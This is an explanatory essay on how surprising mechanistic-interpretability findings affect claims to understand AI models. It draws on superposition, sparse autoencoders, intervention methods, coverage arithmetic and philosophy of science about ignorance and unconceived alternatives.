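# Should surprising interpretability findings raise or lower confidence that we understand AI models?

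## The question and the background it needs

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Researchers measure a model's internal quantities and change some of them to try to work out how the model turns an input into an answer. Occasionally they find that the mechanism behind a behaviour is far larger than they thought, or of a kind they had not considered. Such a finding adds to what they know but also shows that they had been wrong, so people can cite it as progress or as a warning.

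Suppose a team studies how a language model closes quotation marks in the right place. From experience with similar behaviours, it expects about five of the model's internal components to be responsible. After months of experiments, it finds thirty. One member calls this progress, because the team can now name thirty parts of a mechanism where it had only guessed at five. Another calls it proof of ignorance, because the team's confident estimate was off by a factor of six and the same people made all its other estimates in the same way. The two members agree on every measurement but disagree about what else to believe, such as how much of the model remains unexplained and how far to trust the team's next forecast. The word "understanding" covers several such beliefs at once.

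### Why nobody knows in advance what a model contains

Programmers decide each step that conventional software carries out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a neural network, people specify how the model learns but not what it learns. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions or even trillions of numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Nobody knows how to choose good values for them, so engineers start with random ones. The model predicts the next word in a piece of text, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the result to a tomato plant whose gardener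 has watered it and weeded around it but has no idea how it works.

Anyone who has a model on their own computers can read every parameter and record every internal response, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain. But these numbers do not explain the model, and looking at them does not tell a researcher how it will respond to a new prompt.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a sequence of layers. For each word or word fragment, the model holds a long list of numbers. Each layer takes the list, computes an update and adds it, so the list at any depth is the sum of its starting value and the updates from all earlier layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and a block of artificial neurons transforms the information at each position. Activations are the numbers a model computes at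 a layer while processing an input. They change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which are fixed once training ends.

### Features and circuits

Much of the vocabulary for describing activations comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the network InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They proposed that the basic unit of such a network is the feature, a pattern in the activations that represents some property or concept. They described a feature as a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons, though sometimes one neuron is enough. Their best-documented examples are curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at one orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, the detector for the old orientation gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next one began to respond. They also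 set the connection weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got something that behaved much like the original.

Features connect to form circuits, which are sets of model components that together carry out a computation. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector takes its input from detectors for wheels and windows. Olah and colleagues often worked with circuits of fewer than a dozen features. Other researchers describe circuits using much coarser parts, such as whole attention heads. The invented team's count of "thirty components" is therefore meaningful only if the unit is specified, because the same mechanism might consist of thirty features or four attention heads.

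Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no property that these share. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in a language model that may respond to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

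### Superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons to hold them, so that features have to share. This sounds as if it should not work. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose there are two features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, each either absent (0) or present (1), and only one number, *h*, in which to store both. Let the network store the difference:

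*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

A later layer recovers feature 1 from positive values of *h* and feature 2 from negative values. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and *h* is zero, as if neither were there. If each feature is present independently with probability *p*, that happens with probability *p*². For features that occur in one input out of a hundred, it happens once in ten thousand inputs, and the layer recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature. A linear formula applied to *h* never recovers more than half of the variation, however rare the features are, so the network needs a step that sets negative values to zero, which neural networks commonly have.

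The same trick extends to more dimensions. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can carry three features, and each can be read back without error when it occurs alone. When all three occur with equal strength, they cancel out. The scheme is useful because features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime in which the features active at one moment are far fewer than the neurons, the neurons are far fewer than the features, and the features are far fewer than the combinations in which they can occur.

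Superposition certainly occurs in some small networks that researchers built to study it, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe two features that each align with a separate neuron. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, with no loss of information. Whether or not large models use superposition, the number of neurons in a model sets no obvious limit on the number of features, so a researcher who sets out to explain a model does not know how much there is to explain.

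### Sparse autoencoders and variance explained

If features overlap in the activations, researchers need a way to separate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder assigns a direction to each entry in that list, multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results. The sum should be close to the original activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits the number of nonzero entries, either by penalizing their size or by setting a fixed quota. For example, Delisle and Tan (2026) used lists four times as long as the activations and allowed 64 nonzero entries at a time in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers then look at the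 inputs that make a given entry nonzero and try to name the feature it represents.

The standard mark for a sparse autoencoder is variance explained, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. With *h* for the true activations, *ĥ* for the reconstruction and *h̄* for the average activations, it is

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (mean of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

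A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and always guessing the average scores zero.

A high score can mislead when a few enormous activation values place nearly all the variation along a single direction, as in the models Delisle and Tan studied. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction scores well even if it reproduces the rest poorly. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If that direction holds a share *w* of all the variation, the error elsewhere is roughly the reported error divided by 1 − *w*, which for this model means multiplying the reported error by about 890. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) showed that a linear formula can predict about half of the error from the original activations, which suggests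 that the error has structure of its own. A claim to have "explained 99% of this layer" therefore means little unless we know what the 99% is measured against.

### Testing a mechanism by intervention

An accurate description of a model's activations does not show that the model uses the information described, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Researchers test whether the model uses it by intervening, which means removing or changing a component and observing the effect on the output.

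In the most common version, activation patching, the invented team would run the model on a sentence with an open quotation mark and note the probability the model gives to a closing mark, say 90%. The team would then run the model on a similar sentence without an open quotation mark, record what one component computed there, and paste that value into the first run, letting everything else proceed as usual. If the probability drops to 40%, the component's effect is 50 percentage points. Some researchers substitute zero or the component's average value.

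Researchers also test whether a whole circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour degrades when they disable the circuit, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they disrupt everything outside it. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. One reason is redundancy. Quanta Magazine describes models with many separate clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and cases of "self-repair", where other components take over from a part that researchers have switched off. Removing an important component may therefore change almost nothing.

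The number of components found also depends on the choice of threshold. Some automated methods test a model's connections one at a time and discard those whose effect falls below a value the researcher sets. The invented team might have found its five components with a strict threshold and thirty with a lenient one.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Showing that an intervention on a feature changes the model's behaviour reaches only the fifth. The sixth requires an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

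### Larger than expected, or different in kind

The invented team was wrong about a quantity. It had asked how many components there were, and it considered thirty possible but unlikely. Suppose instead that it had found no fixed set of components, and that the model closed quotation marks by one procedure in dialogue and by an unrelated one in news reports. No estimate of the number of components, however cautious, would have prepared the team for that, because it had assumed a single mechanism when it asked the question.

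The image model InceptionV1 provides a milder, real example. One might have predicted its curve detectors, but Olah and colleagues also found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth, blurry texture on the other. These neurons confused them at first, but the purpose later seemed simple, since such a contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. The discovery added a new kind of feature to the list of things a vision model might contain, whereas finding twice as many curve detectors would only have corrected an estimate of their number.

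Philosophers of science have drawn a similar distinction. *Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) separates results in economics that merely surprise from those that "confound", meaning that existing theory also cannot explain them. Its example is preference reversal, a pattern in people's choices that experimenters kept finding until they stopped treating it as a flaw in the experiment and began to look for an explanation. *The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2021) objects that a lot depends on what one counts as the existing theory. Here, finding thirty components would contradict the theory that every simple behaviour has a compact circuit, but would only be a surprisingly large number if the team's theory was that some set of components closes quotation marks. A finding can also be surprising in both ways. If 25 of the thirty components turned out to be backups that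 act only when the main five fail, the team would have a larger mechanism and also a new kind of organisation to explain.

### Surprising to whom?

In this report, a surprising finding is a result that the researchers would have thought unlikely beforehand. Almost any exact result is improbable, so the low probability has to apply to the whole range of similar results. The abstract of *What Makes Something Surprising?* uses its own length as an example. Readers had no reason to expect exactly 190 words, but nobody finds that number surprising. Similarly, the team would have given a low probability to exactly six components, but finding six would not have surprised it. It did think that any number near thirty was unlikely.

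Surprise depends on prior belief, so the same result can surprise one group but not another. In *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, Evans, Petroff and King (2026) imagine two dissertations with identical data, one written for readers who already share the intuitions behind the study and one for readers who do not. Interpretability researchers were divided in this way early on. In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported that many researchers considered the existence of meaningful neurons almost trivial, while many others deeply doubted it. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), when this line of work reached language models, specialists in language processing complained that the newcomers were rediscovering methods their field already had. A result may contradict one group's predictions but not another's, so a claim that a surprising finding reveals ignorance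 should specify whose ignorance it means.

It also matters how broad the mistaken expectation was. *The Argument from Surprise* (Currie, 2017) uses the term "productive surprise" only for results that can conflict with expectations about a wide range of subjects. If the invented team expected five components because of a hunch about quotation marks, finding thirty corrects little beyond that hunch. But if it expected five because it believed that language models handle simple tasks with small circuits, the result casts doubt on its estimates for every other task.

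## What it can mean to understand a model

The member of the invented team who sees progress and the one who sees ignorance could both be right, because "we understand this model" can express at least four beliefs:

- that a particular account of a mechanism is true, such as the account of how the model closes quotation marks
- that the methods are reliable, so that accounts reached in the same way usually turn out to be true
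- that coverage is high, coverage being the share of the model's mechanisms that researchers have explained, out of the estimated total
- that people can predict and change what the model does in situations they have not tested

Finding thirty components instead of the predicted five can strengthen some of these beliefs and weaken others. The team's account of quotation marks has probably improved, but its record of predictions has got worse. Coverage may have gone up or down.

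Nguyen (2026) makes a similar division in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, treating reproducibility, predictability and explainability as separate criteria for a scientific understanding of AI. Reproducibility bears on the reliability of methods. Its weaker form requires that other researchers get similar numbers when they rerun a method, and its stronger form requires that they reach the same conclusion when they vary the set-up. The team's count could pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one if everyone who uses the team's threshold finds thirty components but a slightly stricter threshold leaves twelve.

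### Holding one belief without the others

Suppose the team relied on an automated tool that mislabels most components but happened to get these thirty right. The team's account of quotation marks is true, but the team will still get wrong labels elsewhere, nearly all of the model remains unexplained, and nobody can predict how the model will handle a legal question. Even a true theory of the thing one wants to predict may not be enough to predict it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives the example of aircraft wings. Physicists have long had equations for fluid flow, but the equations become so complex for real turbulence that manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels.

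A method can be reliable before anyone has used it to explain a large language model. A second team might build a hundred small networks by hand, so that it knows how each one works, and find that its method recovers the right mechanism in 95 of them. The team would then have good reason to trust the method, at least on networks like these. But if it has not yet applied the method to a large language model, it has no account of how one works, no coverage of one and no predictions about one.

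High coverage, meaning that a team has explained most of a model's mechanisms, is harder to separate from truth, because a false account explains nothing and should not count toward coverage. But a team that has correctly explained 90 of a model's 100 mechanisms may still be wrong about the one it is working on now. Its methods may not work on the last ten, and that may be why they are still unexplained. If those ten mechanisms operate only in rare situations, the team will fail to predict the model's behavior in the cases it has never seen.

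AI researchers often predict results without any account of the mechanism that produces them. Scaling laws, for example, are formulas that relate a network's error at the end of training to its size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. As Nguyen notes, they hold across many orders of magnitude, so engineers can forecast a large model's error before training it, without knowing any of its circuits. But these formulas predict only the overall error, not what the model will do with a given prompt.

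A correct prediction can also rest on a wrong explanation. Shiffrin and colleagues recount how, in the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. But the explanation he then gave in words was wrong, and would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. The belief about prediction therefore has to concern untested situations, because a mistaken account can fit all the tested ones.

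### Sketches and filler terms

A single account can also be true but incomplete. In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised in a way that produces some phenomenon. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that interpretability researchers are looking for explanations of this kind. A complete explanation would name the parts, describe what each does and show how together they produce the behaviour.

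Few accounts in any science go that far. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, calls an account with gaps a mechanism sketch. Sometimes the gap is visible, like a box with a question mark in a diagram. Often a filler term hides it, a word such as "encodes", "processes" or "inhibits" that names a job without describing how anything does it. The team might write that one attention head "detects" the open quotation mark and "signals" to later layers to close it. That could be true and still leave out how the head distinguishes a quotation mark from an apostrophe and what form the signal takes.

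Filler terms are harmless as long as everyone remembers that they are placeholders, but they mislead when a familiar word makes a gap look filled. Finding thirty components fills a gap in a sketch that mentions only "some components", but it refutes a sketch that specifies five.

Craver also distinguishes an account of how a mechanism could work from an account of how it does work. A researcher who hand-builds a small network that closes quotation marks has found one possible mechanism. Only experiments on the real model can show whether it uses that mechanism.

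### Understanding as an ability

Another philosopher of science, Henk de Regt, holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it that they can use. One sign that they can use it is that they can see roughly what it implies without doing the full calculation. This requirement matters for language models because anyone with a copy of a model can find out exactly how it responds to a prompt by running it, without learning why it responds that way. The invented team would show understanding if it could tell from its account, before running the model, that the model will fail to close a quotation that spans several paragraphs.

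Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, also treats understanding as an ability to make correct inferences about what would happen if things were different. People can demonstrate this ability by controlling something, predicting it or explaining it to others. Each gives a rough measure of how well they understand it. Other things being equal, a mechanic understands an engine better if they can repair more kinds of fault, predict its behaviour over a wider range of conditions or answer a greater variety of questions about it. But people understand different aspects of the same thing. One person knows a computer's software, another knows its hardware, and most owners just know how to use it. Ylikoski concludes that one can always make a claim of understanding more definite by asking exactly what the person has understood.

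By this standard, the team now has a better understanding of how the model closes quotation marks. It can answer "what if" questions about 30 components that it could not have named before. It has also learned that it would have answered some questions wrongly before the experiments. For example, it would have predicted that removing five well-chosen components stops the behaviour altogether, which may well be false because 25 others also contribute.

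### The illusion of explanatory depth

People's feeling that they understand something is a poor guide to whether they do. Ylikoski notes that the feeling helps people decide when to stop searching, but it can come too early. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002.

Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the studies in which Rozenblit and Keil found what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and gave new ratings,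 which were lower. For two of the studies, Gaviria and Corredor report an effect size of 0.49, meaning that the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation, the typical spread of the ratings. People overestimated their knowledge less when asked about film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capital cities.

Trying to explain how a zipper works doesn't make people know less about it. According to Ylikoski, the participants were re-rating what they had known at the start, so the drop in their ratings corrected an overestimate. A surprising finding could likewise correct an interpretability team's overestimate of its understanding, lowering its confidence even as its knowledge grows.

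Some of the drop in ratings has nothing to do with explaining. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, added a control group whose members copied out a description of a room instead of explaining a device. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as those of people who had explained something. The extra drop for the device people had explained was barely statistically significant. Less expectedly, people who had tried to explain one device also lowered their ratings for others, and in the first experiment it made no difference how similar the devices were. In the third experiment, the doubt spread across subjects as different as zippers, snow and trade policy. These results don't show whether one failure is good evidence of others.

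The illusion seems to arise partly because people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including staplers, cars and ballpoint pens. Half saw a picture of each device in its normal state, and half saw it opened up or taken apart. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 with the whole device and 4.22 with the parts, and it was higher with the whole device for 40 of the 41. A picture of a stapler's parts shows more about how staplers work than a picture of its case does, yet it made students less sure that they understood staplers. People who use a language model every day and have a good sense of what it can do are in much the same position as the students who saw the whole stapler.

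The participants were mostly students and online workers rating their understanding of household objects, and it is less clear how far the result applies to scientists. Ylikoski hypothesizes that it applies to them too, for several reasons. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data but hardly any for presenting explanations. Participants in Keil's experiments could compare their answers with an expert's, but scientists at the edge of a field have no such answer to check against. And most scientists rely on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Some evidence also comes from a study, cited by Gaviria and Corredor, in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday ones.

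Shiffrin and colleagues go further, arguing that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, especially when a mathematical model predicts well. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that scientists can stay aware of this by treating their explanations as provisional. That seems right, because an incomplete account misleads only people who think it is complete. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, which means recording one's hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data. The invented team benefited from something similar. If it had not committed to the number five, it could have looked at thirty components and felt that this was about what it had expected.

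### How a finding changes coverage

The effect of a finding on coverage is a matter of arithmetic, once one has settled what to count. Let *K* be the number of units (components, say) that researchers have explained and *T* the estimated total, so that coverage is *K*/*T*. A new finding explains *k* more units and raises the estimated total by *t*. Coverage is now (*K* + *k*)/(*T* + *t*). This is larger than before if *T*(*K* + *k*) > *K*(*T* + *t*). Both sides contain *KT*, which cancels and leaves *Tk* > *Kt*. When *t* is above zero, this means

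*k*/*t* > *K*/*T*

A finding raises coverage only if the ratio of newly explained units to newly added ones is greater than the coverage so far. When coverage is 20%, a finding can add almost five units to the total for each one it explains and still raise coverage. At 90%, it has to explain more than nine units for every ten it adds. The same surprise is therefore more likely to reduce coverage in a model that researchers thought they had almost finished explaining than in one they had barely begun.

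Suppose the invented team had explained 20 of an estimated 100 units before it began studying how the model handles quotation marks. It expected that mechanism to contain 5 of the 80 unexplained units, which left 75 for everything else.

| What the team finds and concludes | Units explained | Estimated total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 5 units, as expected, all explained | 25 | 100 | 25% |
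| 30 units, all explained; the estimate of 75 for the rest stands | 50 | 125 | 40% |
| 30 units, all explained; the rest is also six times larger, so 450 | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| 30 units, only 5 explained; the estimate of 75 for the rest stands | 25 | 125 | 20% |

Two rows of the table contain the same thirty fully explained components, yet coverage doubles in one and halves in the other. They differ only in what the team concludes about mechanisms it has not studied. Coverage would stay at 20% if the rest of the model were about 2.7 times as large as estimated. So the member who sees progress and the member who sees ignorance disagree about that multiplier, which depends on how much one bad estimate discredits the others.

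Coverage can also stay the same while the number of unexplained units grows. In the last row, that number rises from 80 to 100 while coverage stays at 20%. Someone who wants to know how much work remains would call that a setback.

### Counting without natural units

All this assumes that there is something to count, but Williams and colleagues dispute that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Their main example is feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. Depending on the experimenter's choices, the same activations yield either fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between them. Many researchers treat this as a defect of the method because they assume a correct list of features exists. Williams and colleagues answer that biologists manage without a single correct list of parts. Biologists study organs, cells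 and molecules, each a mechanism inside a larger one, and which level matters most depends on what they want to know.

The objection seriously weakens the table. Suppose the original 100 units made up 20 mechanisms of 5 units each, and the team had explained 4 of those mechanisms. Coverage counted by mechanism was then also 20%. After the study it is 5 out of 20, or 25%, whether the mechanisms contain 5 units or 30. The same result therefore gives coverage of 40%, 25% or 10%, depending on the unit and on the estimate for the rest. A change of method can even raise coverage when nobody has learned anything. If a new autoencoder splits the 20 explained features into 60 but the 80 unexplained ones into only 120, coverage rises from 20% to 33%.

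A statement that researchers understand 40% of a model means little unless it specifies the unit. Comparisons over time are still meaningful if the unit stays the same. If the new autoencoder had split every feature into three, coverage would have been 60 out of 300, which is still 20%. The condition *k*/*t* > *K*/*T* applies whichever unit one picks. The result is also still surprising if the team used the same unit for its forecast of five and its count of thirty.

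Williams and colleagues think some decompositions are better than others, and would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. For example, a researcher who wants to detect deception has reason to count the mechanisms involved in deception and ignore the ones for punctuation. When the purpose does not settle the choice, it helps to count in more than one unit. If the team's other estimates stand, the study of quotation marks raises coverage whether one counts components (40%) or mechanisms (25%), so it is fair to say that coverage went up. If the other mechanisms are six times larger too, one count rises and the other falls, and the answer depends on whether one cares about the number of behaviours explained or the number of components behind them.

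## Recognised and unrecognised ignorance

When the hypothetical team finds 30 components but can explain only five, its count of unexplained components rises from 80 to 100. The extra components already existed, but the team had not counted them.

Ignorance is recognised when someone can state the gap as a question, and unrecognised when nobody has thought to ask. Before the study, the team knew that it did not know which components close quotation marks. But if some of those components are backups that act only when others fail, the team did not know they existed, so it could not have asked what activates them.

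A false belief can also hide a gap in knowledge. A team that is sure a mechanism has five components will not look for a sixth. In other cases, nobody has a belief about the subject because it has never come up. Wehling, in *Why Science Does Not Know*, gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Chemists first made them in the late 1920s and valued them for their stability. Some risk assessment took place before mass production began in the 1930s, but nobody considered that the chemicals might rise into the stratosphere, break up and release chlorine.

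Recognised gaps are also commonly called "known unknowns", and unrecognised ones "unknown unknowns". Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made these terms famous at a news briefing in 2002, but people in American defence procurement already used them in the 1960s. The right label depends on whose knowledge one means. For example, a chemist may be unable to identify a substance that other chemists described years ago.

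### Specified ignorance and better questions

Admitting ignorance is not much help unless the admission is specific enough to guide research. In *Three fragments from a sociologist's notebooks*, Merton (1987) used the term "specified ignorance" for an unknown that scientists have identified as needing explanation. For example, researchers could design an experiment to find out what makes the 25 backup components start working when the main five stop, whereas "we don't fully understand punctuation" is too vague to act on.

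Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, thought that new knowledge makes people aware of other things they do not know. In a passage that Wehling quotes, he wrote that "manifest" human ignorance therefore grows along with manifest knowledge. The rise from 80 unexplained components to 100 is a rise in manifest, or recognised, ignorance, and total ignorance may still have fallen.

Merton also noticed that specifying ignorance takes skill and theory, and that scientists with different theories identify different gaps in knowledge. In the invented team, an engineer might ask which components to edit, while a colleague interested in training might ask why the model developed backups. Wehling points out that scientists leave other ignorance unspecified because it seems less important, is harder to study with established methods, or promises less funding and prestige. A field's published list of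 open problems is therefore a poor guide to everything its researchers do not know.

Stuart Firestein, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, made a popular case for valuing ignorance in his 2012 book *Ignorance: How It Drives Science*. The book grew out of a course in which a different scientist talked each week about what they did not know. Firestein uses "ignorance" to mean gaps in what a whole community understands, not stupidity or indifference to facts. He argues that in science ignorance comes after knowledge, not before it as most people assume, because people need to know a good deal before they can ask a useful question.

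On this view, good research produces better questions. That reasonably describes the team's progress, as long as "better" doesn't just mean "more numerous". A question is better if its answer would settle something, or if it no longer rests on a mistake. Firestein compares research to looking for a black cat in a dark room, which is especially hard when there is no cat. The team's question, "Which five components close quotation marks?", was clear, but no such set of five existed. The team had been specific about what it didn't know, but wrong, and the surprising result let it replace the question.

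Firestein's newer book, *It Could Be Otherwise* (2026), is less about the questions scientists ask than about how far those questions can be answered. It argues that discoveries in evolution, complexity and physics have revealed deep uncertainty and even unknowability, and that science should explore what is possible as well as what must be. Ogbunu, in *The complexity of scientific optimism*, describes the book as an argument against determinism, with a case for optimism that is meant to fit the history of scientific progress. Shermer (2026), in *Is the Future Unknowable?*, introduces an interview with Firestein by asking whether uncertainty is a lasting feature of reality or a temporary problem that science will solve.

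This complicates the earlier book's message, since a better question may still have no obtainable answer. It is less clear how much this applies to a trained language model, where the difficulty is making sense of the numbers rather than obtaining them. Still, investigators can fail to understand a complicated system even if nothing about it is random.

### The case for welcoming a surprise

Someone who welcomes the team's result might argue as follows:

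1. The gap in the team's knowledge existed before the discovery.
2. The discovery only revealed it.
3. Researchers can investigate a gap once they know about it.
4. The team is therefore in a better position than before, even if it feels less confident.

It is right to distinguish how much people understand from how much they feel they understand. People who tried to explain how zippers work rated their understanding lower afterwards, but they had not forgotten anything. Still, each of the three premises has exceptions.

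The premise that the gap existed before is usually true for a single model that has finished training. It is weaker for a whole field, because people keep making new things they don't understand. Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science whose work Wehling describes, called this "man-made ignorance", the lack of necessary knowledge about systems that exist only because of human activity. Ravetz was thinking of environmental damage, and argued that relevant ignorance was growing even faster than knowledge.

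Language models fit the definition well. If the team needs a year to explain how one model closes quotation marks, and the developer releases a new model every four months, the developer will have released three more by the time the team finishes. Some of the findings may apply to the new models, but the team cannot assume so. A discovery can also lead to changes that make it out of date and create new gaps in understanding. If the developer reads the team's report and retrains the model to handle quotations better, the retrained model may use components that nobody has examined.

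A surprising result reveals ignorance that was already there. It can also make a research team doubt its other forecasts. Some of those will be wrong, so doubting them is an improvement. But others may be right, and losing confidence in those is a setback, although further checking can restore it.

A discovery can also make other things harder to see. Ludwik Fleck, a Polish bacteriologist, argued in 1935 that scientists learn to see a fact by training within a community that shares a "thought style", and that the same training makes them less able to see what contradicts the fact. Wehling stresses that Fleck did not consider this bad science, because nobody can observe scientifically without such training. After discovering backups, the team may start to classify every apparently idle component as one, and so overlook a component that actually handles quotations in Portuguese.

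**Researchers can investigate it.** This premise has the most exceptions. Sociologists led by David Hess and Scott Frickel use the term "undone science" for research that civil society groups consider valuable but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. As Wehling explains, these are usually known unknowns: someone has stated the question, but powerful institutions have little interest in the answer. Even with funding, the research may not be possible in time for the decision that depends on it, or at all. Similarly, an outside researcher can ask a precise question about the circuits of a company's unreleased model but have no way to examine them.

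The team's own result shows how a surprise can make an easy investigation impractical. To learn how components work together, the team might switch off every possible combination and test the model each time. Five components have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which take about half a minute to test at one per second. Thirty have 2³⁰, or just over a billion, which would take 34 years. The team could still test all 435 pairs in about seven minutes, but would miss effects that appear only when three or more components are switched off together. More computers would help, but each additional component doubles the number of combinations.

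The team is normally better off for knowing about the gap, even if it can't close it, because it can stop relying on a false estimate. But this means better off than it actually was before, not necessarily better off than it thought it was. Suppose a company had decided to use the model because the team said that switching off five components would stop a particular behaviour. Discovering the gap is progress for the team, but it also means the company should reconsider its decision.

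The argument also applies only to the gap that researchers have found. It gives no estimate of how many others remain, and a long series of surprises might suggest that there are many.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford developed a version of that worry in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. He calls it the problem of unconceived alternatives, meaning serious explanations that nobody has yet thought of. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) describes Stanford's main target as eliminative inference, in which scientists list the competing explanations, rule out all but one and accept the one that is left. This works only if the list contains all the serious candidates.

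Suppose the team thinks of three ways the model could track whether a quotation is still open. It could count quotation marks, look back for the latest one, or carry a signal forward from the opening mark. Experiments rule out counting and the forward signal, so the team concludes that the model looks back. A year later, somebody finds the correct explanation, which the team had not considered. The model detects the quoted speaker's style and closes the quotation when the style changes. The team's experiments were competent, but in all their test sentences the style changed exactly where the quotation ended.

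Stanford argues that this has happened repeatedly. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that the features of parents directly caused the similar features of their offspring. According to Ruhmkorff, Darwin did not consider that both might have a common cause, which biologists now identify as genetic material. Stanford finds similar omissions in the work of Francis Galton and August Weismann. He concludes that people are bad at thinking of all the serious possibilities, and that today's scientists probably have the same weakness. In his view, they should therefore use their best theories about remote parts of nature as tools, without believing them to be literally true.

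The alternatives in Stanford's examples were plausible, since later scientists accepted them. He is not appealing to the bare possibility of being wrong, or to the idea that the world might be a dream. Votsis, reviewing the book, notes that the alternatives also had to be roughly as well supported by the evidence of the time as the theories scientists then held.

A surprising finding leaves one fewer unconceived alternative, but Stanford would add that it is also another example of people failing to think of something. A team can therefore learn the right explanation of one behaviour and, from the same finding, become less sure that it has thought of the right explanation for the next.

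### Replies to Stanford

One reply is that a large, mature science can search for alternatives more thoroughly than a few individuals at an early stage, even if each scientist is no more imaginative. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith point out that Stanford's three main figures worked within about 25 years of each other, in a small scientific community. Other scientists soon thought of what they had missed.

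This doesn't yet offer much reassurance about the study of circuits in language models, because the field is young and many of its researchers share the same tools. Ten groups that all use sparse autoencoders may overlook the same kind of mechanism. If the groups used different methods and assumptions, we would have more reason to think that somebody had considered the alternatives.

Stanford answers that the range of serious possibilities may have no definite limit, in which case even a good scientific community could never exhaust it. Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford has shown only that individual scientists are unreliable at noticing alternatives when they exist. This does not show that alternatives always exist, any more than people's failure to notice tigers shows that tigers are always nearby.

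Ruhmkorff also argues that Stanford's historical sample is biased because it consists of theories that scientists later gave up. If scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them, most theories that fail will be replaced by something nobody had thought of at the time. We would expect this pattern however many current theories are safe. Imagine that scientists have replaced 30 out of 100 theories, 27 of them with new ideas. New ideas then replaced 90% of the failed theories, but only 27% of all the theories are known to have had a better rival that nobody had thought of. The true figure could be much higher, because the other 70 may also have such rivals, but we can't tell from the failures alone.

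Stanford did try to choose a hard test. He picked biology because he expected it to have fewer such cases than theoretical physics, and a period recent enough for its scientists to share basic assumptions with modern biologists. That makes his choice of cases less arbitrary, but it still leaves out the successes. The same bias affects interpretability, since a strange mechanism makes a more interesting paper than one everybody expected. Someone who reads only the strange results will overestimate how often researchers are wrong. A log of every forecast the team made, including the dull ones that came true, would be much better evidence.

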